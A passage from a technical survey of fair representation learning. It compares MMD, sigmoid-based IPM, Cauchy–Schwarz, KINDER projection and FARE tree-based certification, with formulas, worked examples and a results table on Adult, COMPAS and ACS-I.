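The witness function in MMD plays a role similar to the adversary's, but it has a formula and a bounded norm, whereas the adversary is limited by its architecture and training.

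When an adversary fails to predict the sensitive attribute from z, a larger or better trained network may still succeed. Deka and Sutherland raise this objection, and their probes recovered the attribute with 100% accuracy from representations trained with the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, even when the adversarial loss had a large weight. Perfect accuracy is possible only if the inputs determine the attribute, which suggests that the encoders received the attribute itself.

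In the FairSplit comparison, a linear probe found gender more easily after adversarial debiasing (80.0%) than with no penalty (71.7%). The debiasing made the model's decisions fairer without hiding gender in the representation.

### A distance with few parameters

*Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposes a much smaller adversary. Its distance is the largest difference in group averages that a single sigmoid unit can produce:

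max over w and c of |E s(w · X + c) − E s(w · Y + c)|, where s(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

If this distance is zero, the distributions are identical. A very steep sigmoid is close to a hard cut-off along the direction w, and two distributions that have the same probability on each side of every cut-off in every direction must be the same.

A small sigmoid distance can still leave group information in the representation. Kim and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the parity gap for a large class of prediction models, including functions in the RBF kernel's space. But a probe can identify every person's group in the row of alternating points from the section on near-zero penalties. With 1,000 points per group, no single cut-off separates the groups by more than 0.001, so the sigmoid distance is at most 0.001.

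The method requires searching for w and c during training, which is easier than training a full adversary. Kim and colleagues report that it is numerically stable. In Deka and Sutherland's experiments, it also brought probe accuracy down to the majority share, at slightly higher weights than MMD-B-Fair. On the five new tasks it was the most accurate method, but its parity gaps were 15 to 46 points.

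Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, extended this approach to attributes such as age in years. A dataset may contain only one person of each exact age, which is too few to estimate a distribution of z. So for each person i, they give every other person j a weight w_ij that is larger when the two ages are close, and compare the weighted distribution of z with the unweighted one. The penalty averages these distances over all n people.

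For this version they returned to MMD, because the sigmoid distance would need a separate search for each person. With MMD, the penalty has a formula:

(1/n) Σᵢ √(Σⱼ Σₖ A_ij A_ik k(zⱼ, zₖ)), where A_ij = w_ij − 1/(n − 1)

and j and k run over everyone except i. Computed directly, this takes about n³ operations, or a million for a batch of 100. HSIC handles continuous attributes with about n².

Kong and colleagues also prove a guarantee for later users. It bounds the gap between the average prediction at a given age and the average prediction overall. Averaged over ages, this gap is at most the penalty's true value plus 2e, where e is the largest error in approximating the user's predictor by a function of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space. The bound is useful for smooth scores, but it doesn't limit the gap for approvals with a hard cut-off. A continuous function must miss a jump from 0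 to 1 by at least 0.5 somewhere, so 2e is at least 1, and the gap between approval rates can't exceed 1 anyway.

### Cauchy–Schwarz divergence

Let W₀ and W₁ be the average kernel values within the two groups, and C the average between them. Squared MMD is W₀ + W₁ − 2C. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* instead penalises

log W₀ + log W₁ − 2 log C.

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between the groups' mean embeddings, whereas MMD is the distance between them. In the worked example with one group at 0, 1 and 2 and the other at 3, 4 and 5, the divergence is 2 log(0.633 / 0.101) = 3.67.

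For two bell curves with standard deviation s and means d apart, the formulas from the second section give a divergence of exactly

d² / (σ² + 2s²).

Unlike squared MMD, this divergence keeps growing when the groups are far apart, so its gradient does not fade. It also stays the same when z gains coordinates that are identical in both groups. In the earlier example, nine such coordinates reduced squared MMD from 0.177 to 0.0013, but the divergence would remain 0.333.

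The second advantage is hard to use in practice because the paper's estimator includes each person's similarity to themselves. With 50 people per group and those ten coordinates, these terms add 0.02 to a within-group average whose true value is 0.004, so the estimated divergence is about 3.5 even for identical groups. This bias matters less in the paper's own experiments, which apply the penalty to a single predicted probability.

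The paper also argues that the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence gives tighter control than the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is never larger for two normal distributions. But this inequality supports the opposite conclusion, because a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence does not guarantee a small Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The next table gives the paper's direct comparison on Adult, COMPAS and ACS-I, a newer census dataset on income. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and the parity gap in points, averaged over ten runs.

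| Dataset and attribute | No penalty | MMD | Cauchy–Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 85.6 / 16.5 | 81.9 / 2.5 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Adult, race | 84.4 / 13.5 | 83.1 / 2.6 | 83.5 / 2.2 |
| COMPAS, gender | 66.9 / 13.2 | 64.8 / 3.1 | 64.3 / 1.3 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0 / 17.2 | 64.4 / 4.4 | 65.6 / 1.8 |
| ACS-I, gender | 82.0 / 10.3 | 80.9 / 2.5 | 81.9 / 0.8 |
| ACS-I, race | 81.2 / 10.1 | 80.2 / 1.5 | 80.8 / 0.8 |

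The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty had the smaller gap in every row and the higher accuracy in all but one. On Adult, however, the differences in the gap are within the variation between runs. The comparison also changes both the distance and where it is applied, because the MMD penalty acts on representations and the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty acts on predictions. A penalty on predictions should equalise predictions better, but there is no reason to expect it to leave less demographic information in z.

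A penalty on the mutual information between predictions and the attribute had an even smaller gap, 0.4 to 1.5 points, in all four Adult and ACS-I rows. For COMPAS with gender, MMD's gap is more than 14 points in the paper's text but 3.1 in its table. This conflict and the inconsistent bandwidth results described earlier make the size of the advantage uncertain.

### Removing directions instead of penalising them

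*KINDER* replaces the penalty with a projection. It works as follows:

1. Turn z into a long vector of random Fourier features.
2. Keep a running average of this vector for each group.
3. Find the directions along which the group averages differ.
4. Remove those directions from everyone's vector, and pass on the rest.

With two groups, the simplest version of the projection removes one direction, the difference between the two mean embeddings. A person's position along that direction is the witness function's value for that person, so the projection deletes the one feature that MMD uses to distinguish the groups. The method has no penalty weight to tune, shrinking z during encoder training has no benefit, and new applicants do not have to state their group.

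After this projection, every linear function of the cleaned vector has the same average in both groups. Approval rates can still differ, because the share of scores above a cut-off depends on more than the average. The group information also remains, because with hundreds of features and only one direction removed, different values of z normally still give different cleaned vectors. The theorem on one-to-one encoders then applies, so an ideal probe predicts the group as well as before.

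Higher-order versions also remove differences in covariance and in some higher moments. The paper proves full independence only under the added assumption that the chosen averages determine the whole distribution of the cleaned vector. For the simplest version, this means assuming that groups with equal means have the same distribution.

Another theorem covers groups that are stretched and shifted copies of a common distribution. Its method removes every direction in which the copies differ, so it leaves nothing if one group is twice as spread out as the other in every direction.

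The experiments compare KINDER with other projection methods. For predicting sentiment from tweets, with dialect as the attribute, KINDER reduced the larger of the two gaps in true positive rates from 25.6 to 16.7 points, while the best of the other methods reduced it to 23.6. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.2%. For predicting occupations from biographies, KINDER reduced the largest gap for any occupation from 47.3 to 41.5 points, and accuracy rose by one point. These gaps describe one classifier's decisions, so they do not measure how much demographic information a non-linear probe could recover.

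### Certifying a bound with a restricted encoder

*FARE* (2022) restricts the encoder to a decision tree so that a statistical procedure can bound the unfairness of every later classifier. If z records only which leaf a person reaches, it has few possible values. The total variation distance between the groups' distributions of z is then half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each leaf, and this distance caps the parity gap of every classifier on z.

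A standard concentration bound shows how much data the audit needs. Suppose the tree has 16 leaves, and the auditor has data on 5,000 people from each group that weren't used to build it. With 95% confidence, the true distance exceeds the measured one by at most 9.5 points. If the measured distance is 5 points, the auditor can therefore certify at that confidence level that no classifier has a parity gap above 14.5 points. With 50,000 people per group, the margin falls to 3 points. This bound is far more practical than the earlier one for neural encoders, which needed millions of people and limited only MMD.

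A tree also removes fine patterns that a kernel may miss. If it cut the row of alternating points into 16 intervals, the groups' counts in each interval would differ by at most one person, and no classifier that used only the intervals could have a parity gap above 0.8 percentage points.

Everyone in a leaf becomes indistinguishable, so z may lose details that a later task needs. *FARE* nevertheless reports tight bounds on several datasets, with trade-offs between accuracy and fairness similar to those of earlier methods that offer no practical guarantee. The certificate applies to people drawn from the same population as the audit sample and must be recomputed if that population changes.
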